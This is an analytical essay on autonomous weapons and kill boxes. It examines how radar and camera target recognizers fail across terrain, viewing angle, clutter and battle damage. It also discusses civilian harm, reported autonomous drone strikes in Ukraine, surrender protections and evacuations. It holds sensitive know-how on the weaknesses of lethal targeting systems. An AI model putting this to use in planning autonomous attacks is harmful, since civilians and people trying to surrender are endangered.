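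Weighting by area fails because a recognizer's errors depend on the objects it scores, and those objects aren't spread evenly over the ground. Here 5% of the ground holds 90% of the vehicles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A company whose cars drive more miles, or on harder roads, has more chances to record a crash, so a crash count means little without a denominator. For a recognizer, the denominator should be the number of objects it scores.

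Engineers generally express a mine detector's false alarm rate per unit of area or time, according to Simonson's *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems*. This works well for clutter that covers the ground fairly evenly, such as stones or scrub. It could even work for the village, if testers had measured a separate rate there. Nine false alarms in 5 square kilometres is 1.8 per square kilometre, and adding the open ground's 0.1 false alarms to the village's nine gives 9.1 again. But the rate of 1.8 depends on this village having 36 vehicles per square kilometre. In a village with 12, the same recognizer would produce 0.6 false alarms per square kilometre.

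A test report that pools all the vehicles would mislead the staff in another way. If half the test vehicles had stood in the open and half in villages, the pooled rate would be 2.75%, which predicts 5.5 false engagements in this box. The pooled rate depends on which vehicles the testers chose as well as on the recognizer.

The figure of 9.1 false engagements is only an average. If each error is independent, the chance of completing the search without one is about 1 in 9,000, by the formula that Jacques uses for false attacks. Weighting by area would have put that chance at nearly 1 in 4. But errors may cluster. A rate of 5% in villages could mean that the recognizer occasionally misreads any vehicle, or that it always misreads one model of pickup that made up 5% of the vehicles in the test. If it always misreads that pickup, there would be no false engagements in a village where nobody owns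 one, and 60 in a village where a third of the vehicles are that model.

### Shrinking and reshaping the box

Commanders can respond to the village by redrawing the box. The results depend much more on which ground they remove than on how much.

| Box | Area (km²) | Civilian vehicles | Expected false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 9.1 |
| Without half of the open ground | 52.5 | 190 | 9.05 |
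| Village alone | 5 | 180 | 9.0 |
| Without the village | 95 | 20 | 0.1 |

Removing half of the open ground nearly halves the box but prevents almost no false engagements, assuming, as the table does, that the vehicles in the open are evenly spread. Shrinking the box to the village alone makes it 20 times smaller but leaves 99% of the expected errors. The smaller box is more uniform than the original, so the commander knows which error rate applies, but that rate is 5%. A drone can also inspect a smaller box more quickly.

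Excluding the village works far better in this example. The commander gives up 5% of the ground and avoids 99% of the expected false engagements. The exclusion may mean missing more of the targets if there are tanks in the village too. The new boundary restricts only the weapon, so traffic from the village can still enter the remaining area.

Suppose 40 vehicles drive out of the village during the window and the weapon encounters them in the open. If walls and roofs caused the recognizer's errors in villages, its error rate for these vehicles falls to 0.5%, adding an expected 0.2 false engagements. If the errors occurred because villagers' vehicles carry bulky loads that look like turrets, the rate stays at 5%, adding an expected two. Testers who recorded only "village, 5%" cannot tell the commander which to expect. Redrawing the box deals with errors caused by the place, but vehicles with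 bulky loads can still drive into the new box.

A shorter time window reduces the number of vehicles that drive into the search area, but it does little to keep the weapon from encountering the 180 already parked in the village, which it could reach on its first pass.

### An open-sea area

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the high seas and deserts as examples of structured settings without civilians. Even there, they want a person to approve each attack on people or on anything with people inside. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), some long-range anti-ship missiles can already select particular targets among groups of ships, within limits that people set beforehand.

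A kill box covering a square of ocean 10 kilometres on each side, far from land, works well as a stand-in for a tested background of water. The whole box is water and will still be water in two hours, a chart is enough to confirm this, and nobody who learns about the box can change it. Waves and light vary with the weather, so the box can't ensure that they match the tested conditions.

The box and the time window cannot by themselves ensure that civilian ships are absent. A cargo ship at 15 knots, about 28 kilometres per hour, can cross the square in 22 minutes. To be sure that no such ship enters during a two-hour window, the staff would have to know about every one within about 56 kilometres of the box when the window opens. That is an area of some 12,000 square kilometres, 120 times the size of the box, and it would be larger for faster vessels. A radar aircraft can search open water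 much more easily than a landscape of hills and buildings, so the check may be feasible. But the assurance then comes from the radar search, and the crew uses the box only to decide where to centre it.

The staff could instead declare the area closed to civilian shipping and enforce the closure, one of the controls on the environment that Boulanin and colleagues describe. Here, closing the area changes the traffic in a way that makes the attack safer. The closure depends on ships hearing and obeying the warning, which may also reach the enemy.

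### A desert road

According to Jacques, false attack rates depend heavily on the setting. A search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert should have a much lower rate than a search for a command van near a highway intersection. A desert with a road through it combines features of both settings.

Imagine a box 10 kilometres square, nearly all sand, with a straight road running across it. The road and its verges are 100 metres wide and take up 1% of the area. Sixty civilian vehicles an hour pass along the road at 60 kilometres per hour, so about ten are inside the box at any moment. There are no other civilian vehicles in the box.

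Suppose a kill box is 99% sand, and every civilian vehicle in it is on a tarmac road. The sand is uniform and stays put, and a photograph can confirm that it is there and that nothing is parked on it. By area, the box closely matches a desert test range. But the recognizer will see each civilian vehicle against tarmac, so if the testers measured its error rate only against sand, they did not test it in the conditions where it will encounter those vehicles.

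Suppose the false engagement rate on tarmac turns out to be 0.5% per vehicle anyway. A photograph taken as the window opens shows ten vehicles, which gives an estimate of 0.05 false engagements. Over two hours, 120 more vehicles arrive. If the weapon encounters each of the 130 vehicles once, the expected number of false engagements is 0.65, thirteen times the estimate from the photograph.

Trimming empty sand from the box changes neither the number of vehicles nor the expected false engagements. Halving the time window cuts the number of vehicles to 70 and the expected false engagements to 0.35, and a ten-minute window cuts them to 20 and 0.1. A time limit helps much more here than it did in the village because most of the vehicles the weapon could mistake for a target arrive after the search begins. Taking the road out of the box would remove all 130 vehicles, but it would also remove any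 missile launcher using the road.

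## Terrain, clutter and viewing angle

A kill box is more likely to hold terrain constant than any other tested condition, because the ground inside it doesn't move. There is plenty of radar evidence on the effect of terrain, because engineers have tested vehicle recognition on the same public set of radar images since the 1990s. Their experiments also measure the effect of viewing angle, which a kill box controls much less well.

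### How engineers test radar recognizers

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where its corners and flat plates reflect the signal straight back, and a dark shadow, where it blocks the beam. The grass, trees and walls around it are called clutter.

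*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds patches that may contain a target, and classification, which identifies what each one is. Many experiments test only classification, by giving the software a small image with one vehicle in it and having it identify the type.

The usual radar test images come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. The standard version shows ten vehicles, including two tanks, several armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. They stood on flat grassland while the radar recorded them from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

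Under MSTAR's standard operating conditions, engineers train the software on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. Modern networks identify about 99% of the vehicles correctly in this test. Extended operating conditions change something between training and testing, such as the depression angle, the version of the vehicle or how much of it is hidden. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) counted more than 33 kinds of extended test, which makes many published results hard to compare.

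These tests measure how often a system correctly identifies which of ten known vehicles is in a picture. They rarely include anything else, so a score of 99% does not mean a false alarm rate of 1%. MSTAR does contain an object that isn't a vehicle, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that most researchers leave it out. Mistaking one tank for another also lowers the score as much as mistaking the bulldozer for a tank, although only the second mistake could cause a weapon to attack a bulldozer. The scores are better evidence of how quickly recognition degrades when conditions change than of how many false engagements to expect.

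### Looking down more steeply

A steeper view changes which corners and plates of a vehicle reflect the signal back to the radar, and it shortens the vehicle's radar shadow. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 8 metres long when the radar views it from 17° above the horizontal, and 2.5 metres long at 45°.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared 18 methods trained on images of three MSTAR vehicles taken at 17°. They report average accuracies of 98% at 30° and 76% at 45°, though the results in their table average slightly less, 96% and 73%. At 45°, the best method scored 92% and the worst 36%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing.

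Those results are dated, and newer tests are harder. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an image collection they built to replace MSTAR by flying a radar drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. When the software was trained on images from all four angles and all five scenes, the best method identified 96% of the vehicles correctly. When it was trained only on images taken at 15°, accuracy fell steeply as the test angle moved away from 15°.

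| Test | Vehicle types | Training angle | At 30° | At 45° | At 60° | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, average | 3 | 17° | 98% | 76% | not tested | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, best method | 40 | 15° | 63% | 45% | 21% | 2.5% |
| Shaya | 40 | 15° | 55% | 41% | 22% | 2.5% |

Picking the right vehicle from 40 types is much harder than picking it from three, so the lower figures for the newer collection don't mean that the software has got worse. The last row comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), which used the same collection but fewer training images. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on nearly three times as many images, and it scored about nine points higher at 30° and four points higher at 45°, but no higher at 60°. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but extra images at one angle seem to help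 little when the weapon's sensor views the target from a very different one.

Shaya also tried 14 combinations of training angles while keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on angles both above and below the test angle hardly helped. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. The result might be different with more images at every angle.

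An army can avoid much of this problem by recording its own vehicles from every height and side. It will have fewer images of the enemy's newest tank, and perhaps of the local buses. Shaya imitated such gaps by training the network on 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and on the other ten only at 15°. At 60°, the network correctly identified just 9% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22% when it had been trained on no 60° images at all. It mistook about 90% of the ten types' images for one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°, apparently because it had learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those types.

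All of these vehicles were civilian, so the tests did not compare buses with tanks. But if a recognizer were trained on tanks from every angle and on buses only from low angles, the same effect could make it mistake a bus seen from above for a tank. Tests on tanks alone would not reveal this error, because the recognizer could still identify tanks correctly, just as Shaya's network still identified 69% of the 30 familiar types correctly at 60°.

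### The box does not set the angle

A kill box has set altitudes as well as boundaries on the ground, but these don't fix the viewing angle, which also depends on the distance to the target. For a radar at a height of 3,000 metres, the angle down to a vehicle is 17° at a horizontal distance of 9.8 kilometres, 30° at 5.2 kilometres and 45° at 3 kilometres. Vehicles at these three distances could all be within 7 kilometres of one another and fit in a single keypad of the kill box grid. A weapon could therefore encounter the whole range of angles in the MSTAR tests while staying at one height and inside its box.

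Hills add to the variation in viewing angle. A slope that tilts a vehicle 10° towards the radar has much the same effect on the view of its hull as looking down 10° more steeply.

The direction of approach also matters. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained the software only on views from a 60° arc around each vehicle and tested it on the other 300°. The best method was 29% accurate. Accuracy was higher, up to 47%, in the arc that mirrors the training views, probably because the left side of a vehicle looks much like the right side reversed. Changing the radar's frequency band had far less effect, with the best method still 89% accurate.

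A commander can choose the direction from which a weapon enters the box, but the angle at which it sees a vehicle also depends on which way the vehicle is facing, which the enemy controls. On a straight road, vehicles mostly point one of two ways, so a set approach would narrow the range of viewing angles. In a field or a village, they may point in any direction.

Viewing angle therefore fails two of the four tests for a good proxy, because it differs from vehicle to vehicle and keeps changing as the weapon moves. But it is unusually easy to check, because the weapon can calculate its depression angle from its height and its distance to the object. Shaya suggests that software should compare this angle with those in the training images for each candidate type, and pass the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. A weapon with no analyst could hold its fire instead. Either rule would restrict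 the angle directly, which the box's boundary does not.

### Recognizing the field instead of the tank

Even from a familiar angle, software can score well using little information from the vehicle itself. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, in both training and testing, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of grass. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer ATRNet-STAR images, with a square around each vehicle blanked out, it scored 63%, versus 2.5% for guessing.

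A classifier could identify a vehicle from the surrounding grass only if the grass differed between vehicle types in a way that the training and test images shared. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found such a pattern in MSTAR. The contrast in brightness between vehicle and background varied by vehicle type, and in almost the same way in both sets of images. Details of how the images were originally collected might explain this, but they are not public.

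They also measured how much eight networks relied on the background, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce a result together. Here the players are three regions of the image: the clutter C, the target T and the shadow S. Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle when it sees only the regions in brackets and noise replaces the rest. The credit due to the clutter is

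φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)],

where ∅ means that noise has replaced all three regions. Each bracket is the change in the score when the clutter joins the regions already visible. The fractions average these changes over every order in which the three regions could appear.

Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the credit, depending on the network. Choosing a recognizer by its test score would have meant choosing the network that relied most on clutter. That network had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, but the vehicle itself accounted for only 27% of its credit.

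When Li and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of the clutter, the networks relied on it less. Large networks still used its texture.

Learning from more radar images doesn't necessarily stop a network from relying on the background. Shaya repeated the blanking experiment with SARATR-X, a network that had already learned general features from about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle missing, it scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network, so it relied on the background even more.

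Matching the ground in a kill box to the test range may not be enough. If a weapon's test score depended on the patches of grass where each type of tank stood, the weapon could do worse even on the same field, because the enemy's tanks would stand elsewhere. A high score doesn't have to depend on those patches, though. When Shaya showed a network only the vehicle and a narrow margin of ground, it still scored 98.5% on MSTAR.

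### The same vehicle on new ground

*IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested a network designed to suppress clutter and trained on computer-generated radar images of ten military vehicles. The researchers then cut real vehicles and their shadows out of MSTAR images and pasted them onto rural and urban backgrounds that were new to the network. Its accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 93.4%, while that of a more conventional baseline network fell from 91.5% to 86.5%.

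That is a good result, although even the better network made about 65% more mistakes on the new backgrounds. Networks without this kind of design can do much worse. According to Shaya's review of earlier work, accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images.

Jang and colleagues also varied the brightness of the original background without changing its pattern. When they reduced the ratio of vehicle signal to clutter by 3 decibels, which made the background about 40% brighter, their network's accuracy dropped from 96% to 70%.

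Pasting a vehicle onto a new background leaves its echoes and shadow intact, but real surroundings can alter both. A building's radar shadow can cover a car parked behind it. In an effect called layover, the echo from a nearby treetop can land on the car in the image because the treetop is closer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so its echo returns sooner.

ATRNet-STAR contains these effects. In its scene test, the software is trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles in a city, at a factory and in woodland. Liu and colleagues report that the best of ten methods, HDANet, scored 34%. Jang and colleagues also tested HDANet, and pasted backgrounds lowered its score only from 89% to 88%. The two tests use different vehicles and training images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tests with pasted backgrounds greatly understate the difficulty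 of new terrain.

Shaya examined how much of the fall came from the background. The network scored 97% on new images from its training scenes and 23% on images from other scenes. Hiding most of the background raised the score in the other scenes to 31%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Some of it may have come from the ground still visible beside the vehicle, since the images kept a square 80 pixels wide around vehicles that were typically about 45 pixels across. Much of the rest could have come from changes in the vehicle's own echoes where nearby objects hid or overlapped it.

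Many of the mistakes behind these scores were probably confusions between similar cars, which would not lead to an attack. A recognizer that only has to tell tanks from lorries might lose far less accuracy in a new scene. But a weapon has to find vehicles before it can identify them, and finding them also gets harder in new scenes. When Liu and colleagues tested methods that both locate vehicles and identify their type, the best score fell from 95.5 out of 100 under standard conditions to 37.2 in the new scenes.

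Detection from camera images can also get worse in a new place. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) compares four vehicle detectors on aerial photographs of Utah. One version of each detector was trained on other photographs of Utah, and another on photographs of Selwyn, a district of New Zealand. The versions trained on Utah scored at least 25.7% higher on AP50, a measure that counts a detection as correct if its outline overlaps the true one well enough. The Utah and Selwyn photographs came from different providers, so terrain is only one possible reason for the difference.

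### Two fields with the same name

A map might call all of MSTAR's backgrounds flat grassland. Li and colleagues point out that the vegetation's height, sparseness and water content can all affect the radar echo. Two fields with the same map label can therefore produce different echoes, and one field's echo can differ between spring and autumn. Jang and colleagues' test shows how much a change in brightness alone could matter, although they made the change on a computer and did not compare real fields.

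Mapmakers choose categories such as grassland, desert and town because they are useful to people, so the boundaries between them need not match the places where a recognizer's error rate changes. "Town" can cover both wide streets of single-storey houses and narrow streets between apartment blocks, where the taller buildings hide more vehicles from radar and produce more layover.

To check the ground properly, a staff would need images of it from the same kind of sensor, taken from similar angles, to compare with the test images. Comparing average brightness would be a start, but it would miss differences in texture and in what stands next to the vehicles. The most direct check would be to place known vehicles on similar ground and measure the errors again. That is feasible on friendly territory, but doing it in the kill box itself would usually mean putting the vehicles where enemy forces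 are.

As with the village, the terrain that matters is the ground where the vehicles are. In a box that is 90% open field and 10% woodland, a tank company that expects an air attack may well be under the trees. In the scene test by Liu and colleagues, seven of the ten methods correctly identified fewer than 7% of the vehicles in woodland, and the best managed 28%. Those networks had trained only on open ground. A recognizer trained in woodland should do better, but tests run only in fields can't measure how much better.

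Terrain is more stable than anything else the recognizer depends on, so if the ground in the box matches the test ground when the weapon arrives, it will usually still match when the time window closes. A mismatch will usually last as well, and shortening the window will not fix it. The ground in the box can be treated as tested terrain only after someone has shown that the two produce similar sensor data.

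### What fighting does to the ground

Commanders draw kill boxes where they expect to attack, and attacks create new clutter such as wrecks, craters and rubble. Farmland that matched the test conditions in the morning may not match them after an hour of shelling.

Wrecks are the most obvious difficulty, because a burnt-out tank keeps much of its shape and metal. Suppose a box holds ten tanks and the first weapon destroys four. An hour later, a second weapon arrives with a recognizer that reports as tanks 90% of the intact tanks it meets and half of the wrecks. On average it reports 5.4 intact tanks and two wrecks, so about 27% of its reports are wrecks, although the box held none when the first weapon entered. The figure of one half is invented, and the real one would depend on the damage and on whether the engineers had included wrecks in their tests.

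Attacking a wreck mostly wastes a munition. It could also kill people who are recovering the dead or treating survivors beside it.

A crater tends to appear in a radar image as a dark patch with a bright one beyond it, because its near wall is hidden from the radar and its far wall faces it. A vehicle normally appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it. A single crater may therefore be easy to rule out as a target, but several close together, or one beside a vehicle, make a more confusing image.

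Rubble can hide part of a vehicle or break up its shadow, removing a useful clue. In the network by Jang and colleagues, shadows accounted for 38% of the influence on decisions. A building's collapse can also replace a plain roof with metal beams and corners that reflect strongly.

The measurements most relevant to rubble are those for buildings and trees in ATRNet-STAR, though none of its five scenes is a battlefield. They make it plausible that rubble around a vehicle would reduce accuracy, but give little indication of how often rubble alone would set off a false alarm.

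Drawing a kill box can change the clutter inside it, because the box directs fire into that area. After early strikes, the area may no longer match the conditions in which any later weapon was tested. The last look at the area before the second weapon is used therefore needs to come after the first weapon's strikes, even if the order gives both weapons the same area and time window.

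## Civilian presence

An autonomous attack can endanger civilians in two ways. The recognizer may mistake their cars, lorries or buildings for targets. The weapon may also hit a correctly identified target and kill civilians nearby. An order that confines a weapon to an area may be meant to address either problem, and a boundary can solve one without reducing the other.

### Wrong targets and bystanders

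The expected number of civilians hurt in an attack is roughly

H = F·a + K·b

where F is again the expected number of false engagements, a is the average number of civilians hurt in each, K is the expected number of correct engagements, and b is the average number of civilians hurt near each of those. A recognizer's test results help to estimate F and K. They give no information about a or b, which depend on where people are.

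Suppose a weapon with four munitions is expected to make 0.1 false engagements, each hurting two civilians, and 3.9 correct ones, each hurting half a civilian on average. With these invented figures, the expected number of civilians hurt is 0.2 + 1.95 = 2.15. A perfect recognizer would send all four munitions at real targets, which would reduce the total only to 2.0. Moving the attack to a place with the same vehicles but no bystanders would reduce it to 0.2. A better recognizer hardly helps here, though it would have helped a great deal in the earlier village example, where the danger came from misclassified vehicles.

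The two problems don't always occur together. A long-stay car park holds hundreds of vehicles that a recognizer could mistake for targets, while their owners are miles away. A tank in the yard of a block of flats may have no civilian vehicles near it but forty people in the cellar. A photograph that shows no civilian vehicles is therefore fairly good evidence about F but poor evidence about b.

Staffs could estimate b from population density, but the average misleads for the same reason that weighting error rates by area does. A munition that is dangerous within 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres, an area that holds an average of 1.3 people at 1,000 people per square kilometre. But people gather around some of the things that weapons are designed to detect. For example, customers at a petrol station stand a few metres from the fuel.

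### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That evening, bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. Later accounts report three dead. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

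Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation that attributed the deaths to a drone with no human operator. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian type that looks like a small model aeroplane. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays the investigation, it was flying in a group of about six. None was transmitting, and they carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside the drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera image to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

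The operators reportedly sent the drone towards a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target. The Insider reports that the software had been trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that civilians were sheltering near the explosion.

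Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war. Nvidia provided some outside support by confirming, from the reporters' photographs, that the computers in two other drones from the attacks were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, though investigators told the paper they had examined it. A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but much weaker evidence about what the drone was aiming at. For that, the published accounts rely on what the Ukrainian experts say they read in the code.

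### What went wrong, and for whom

None of these accounts describes a recognition error, such as the software mistaking a person, a car or the building for a propane tank. The software may have identified the tanks correctly and the weapon then failed to reach them, or it may not have found them yet. If the software did identify a tank, it did what its makers had trained it to do. The people who chose the target have to answer whether propane at a city petrol station was lawful to attack, and a false alarm rate does not measure lawfulness.

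The reported failure was in navigation, as the drone could not fly around an obstacle in its path. A recognition test on still images would not have revealed this, because the object is already in the picture. The usual way of counting false engagements would also miss it, because that method assumes the weapon hits the target it selects, when it can select correctly and still explode somewhere else.

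The presence of people at the station mattered more than the drone's recognition or navigation, because nobody would have died there if it had been empty, whatever the drone hit. The drone would still have hit the building with a better recognizer. If its navigation had been better, it would have reached the propane tanks, and it might have killed more people because there were people and cars around the station.

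If the operators did assign a single petrol station, the area was perhaps 100 metres across, far smaller than any keypad in the kill box grid. But like the box shrunk to the village alone, it covered a place where people gather. The time of day might have mattered more than the size of the area, since a petrol station has fewer customers at night than in the morning. Operators would choose the hours on that basis only if they wanted to spare the people there.

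### A station, an area or a direction

The accounts differ on how precisely the operators set the location. The Insider writes of "a specific gas station". dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* describes the drone flying to the area of a station, which could include the surrounding streets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the instructions specified the tanks themselves. All three rely on the same newspaper investigation, so the differences may come from paraphrase and translation.

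The accounts also differ slightly on where the drone exploded. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) quoted the regional governor that day as saying that it hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. Later accounts put the explosion near the station. Both could be true if the building stood at the edge of the plot.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who advises the government, described how such drones work in general in an interview the day after the strike, NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He said that they follow a route to a designated point by comparing images, then look for a target, and that they usually run YOLOv5, a widely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and scores each one. Two months later, in Gwara Media's *Russia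 outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he described a looser method, in which an operator can give the drone a direction and a picture of a warehouse and tell it to attack the first warehouse it detects.

A petrol station on a plot 100 metres square covers 0.01 square kilometres, and a military staff could find out who uses it. A weapon that is only given a direction searches everything its camera passes over. Beskrestnov gives the Molniya's range as 50 to 60 kilometres, so if its camera takes in a strip 500 metres wide, the search could cover 25 square kilometres or more, at least 2,500 times the area of the station. Nobody can know beforehand which warehouse it will come to first or who will be inside.

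When operators specify a direction and a type of object to attack, the object type almost entirely determines who the victims are. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this already happened in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators chose a kind of target but never chose the three people who died. This fairly describes the operators' intent, but it is less convincing as a claim about what they could foresee, because anyone who sends explosives to a working petrol station in the morning can expect customers to be there.

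### Everything in a set area

A Ukrainian test relied entirely on the area instead. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten of his quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in 2024 without any human direction. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The test took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) locates it more precisely around Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut.

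The drones cut their communications link and searched for targets with their own software. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* says that they chose targets within a given radius. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the maker's description of the result: "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

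With an instruction like that, software has to find people but doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians. Whoever set the radius made that distinction by assuming that only soldiers were inside it. If the area held 50 soldiers and two civilians, and the drones were equally likely to find any of them, one victim in 26 would be a civilian. A better detector would find more of both without changing that share.

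It is unclear whether the assumption was sound. The front near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 was dangerous, so few civilians would have been walking in the fields. But Ukrainian officials said that spring that roughly 700 people still lived in the town, out of about 12,000 before the war. The published location is too vague to tell how far these residents were from the drones.

There is little evidence about the result. Accounts based on the New Scientist interview report two dead Russian soldiers, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes "at least two". The drones sent back no video, so the count must have come from another source, such as a later inspection of the ground. We can't tell from the count what each drone detected or passed over, what the soldiers were doing when a drone reached them, or what the other drones hit.

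The whole story comes from Kokhanovskyy, a manufacturer with a stake in it. Small Wars Journal notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, which still require a person at the last step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and he told New Scientist that his company had not repeated it. The story is plausible, since the parts needed are cheap and common, but the trial left little for anyone else to check.

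### Surrender and wounds

Even if every person in the area was a Russian soldier, the drones could have attacked someone unlawfully. Article 41 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because he is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. This protection applies even in a front-line trench, as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

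A soldier can gain protection from attack within a second by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. Because he does not have to move, the boundary of a kill box cannot separate him from a soldier beside him who is still shooting. A shorter time limit does not help much either. Fewer soldiers will surrender while the weapon is searching, but those who do are just as exposed.

Drone crews sometimes see a soldier trying to surrender. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew saw him on their screen, dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines. He lived because someone was watching the video and understood his gestures. The quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's test had no video link, and by his account their instruction made no exception for anyone surrendering.

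Attacks also leave wounded people in the area. If the first of ten drones cripples a soldier, the second may find him lying where he fell. He is now easier to hit, but it is unlawful to attack him. Later drones in a swarm are therefore more likely than earlier ones to encounter people they must not attack, even if nobody has entered or left the area.

A recognizer could in principle learn to detect raised hands or a motionless body. Its designers would have to measure how often it missed them, in mud and at odd angles. A soldier who lies still to hide also looks much like one who is unconscious. Such problems are part of why the Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people. Restricting the weapon to tanks and radars avoids most of these difficulties, but a crew may be climbing out of a burning tank when the next munition arrives.

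### After an evacuation order

Commanders often have reason to think an area is empty because civilians have been ordered to leave. Such orders have generally gotten a high percentage of civilians to go, but the number who stayed has still been large.

Before US and Iraqi forces attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004, they spent weeks urging its roughly 300,000 residents to leave. Published estimates of the share who left range from 70% to 90%. Even this successful evacuation left between 30,000 and 90,000 people in the city, and the width of that range shows how little anyone knew about who was still there.

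During the battle, the Associated Press reported that American troops were turning back men of fighting age who tried to leave the city, while letting women, children and the elderly through. The troops wanted to stop insurgents from escaping, but the policy also kept in the city the civilians whom a sensor or a soldier would find hardest to tell from fighters. For a weapon that recognizes people, the evacuation would have reduced the number of civilians it encountered but increased the share it could mistake for fighters.

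Ukraine ordered civilians out of the Donetsk region in the summer of 2022. Pokrovsk, a mining town there, had about 60,000 people before the full-scale invasion. Regional officials put the number at around 7,000 at the start of 2025. By that autumn, three years after the order, they estimated that roughly 1,200 civilians remained, 2% of the earlier population, while Russian soldiers were already fighting in the town. In Kostiantynivka, another front-line town in the region, officials counted about 8,500 civilians in the summer of 2025.

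These counts are rough because officials can't go door to door under shellfire, and some people hide from evacuation teams or come back. An error of a few hundred either way would not change the conclusion that the area is not empty.

Many of the civilians who remain after an evacuation are old or ill, or have nowhere to go, and they spend much of their time in cellars. Evacuation therefore reduces the risk of mistaken targeting more than the risk to civilians from strikes on correctly identified targets. Most of the cars leave, so a recognizer looking for vehicles has far fewer chances to mistake one for a target. But the remaining people are close to the fighting and out of sight, and a correct hit on a tank outside can still collapse a house on them.

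Aerial pictures that show no one don't establish that an area is empty. Suppose a drone's pictures reveal any given household with a probability of 20%, because most people are indoors. If ten people live alone in ten separate houses, the chance that the pictures show nobody is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the same ten people share one cellar, the chance is 80%. Seeing no one is therefore some evidence of an empty area in the first case but almost none in the second, and the staff doesn't know which case applies.

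Civilians who ignore an evacuation order, or never hear it, keep their legal protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. But the order can tempt a commander to treat anyone who stayed as an enemy.

### Why the Brimstone missile got a laser

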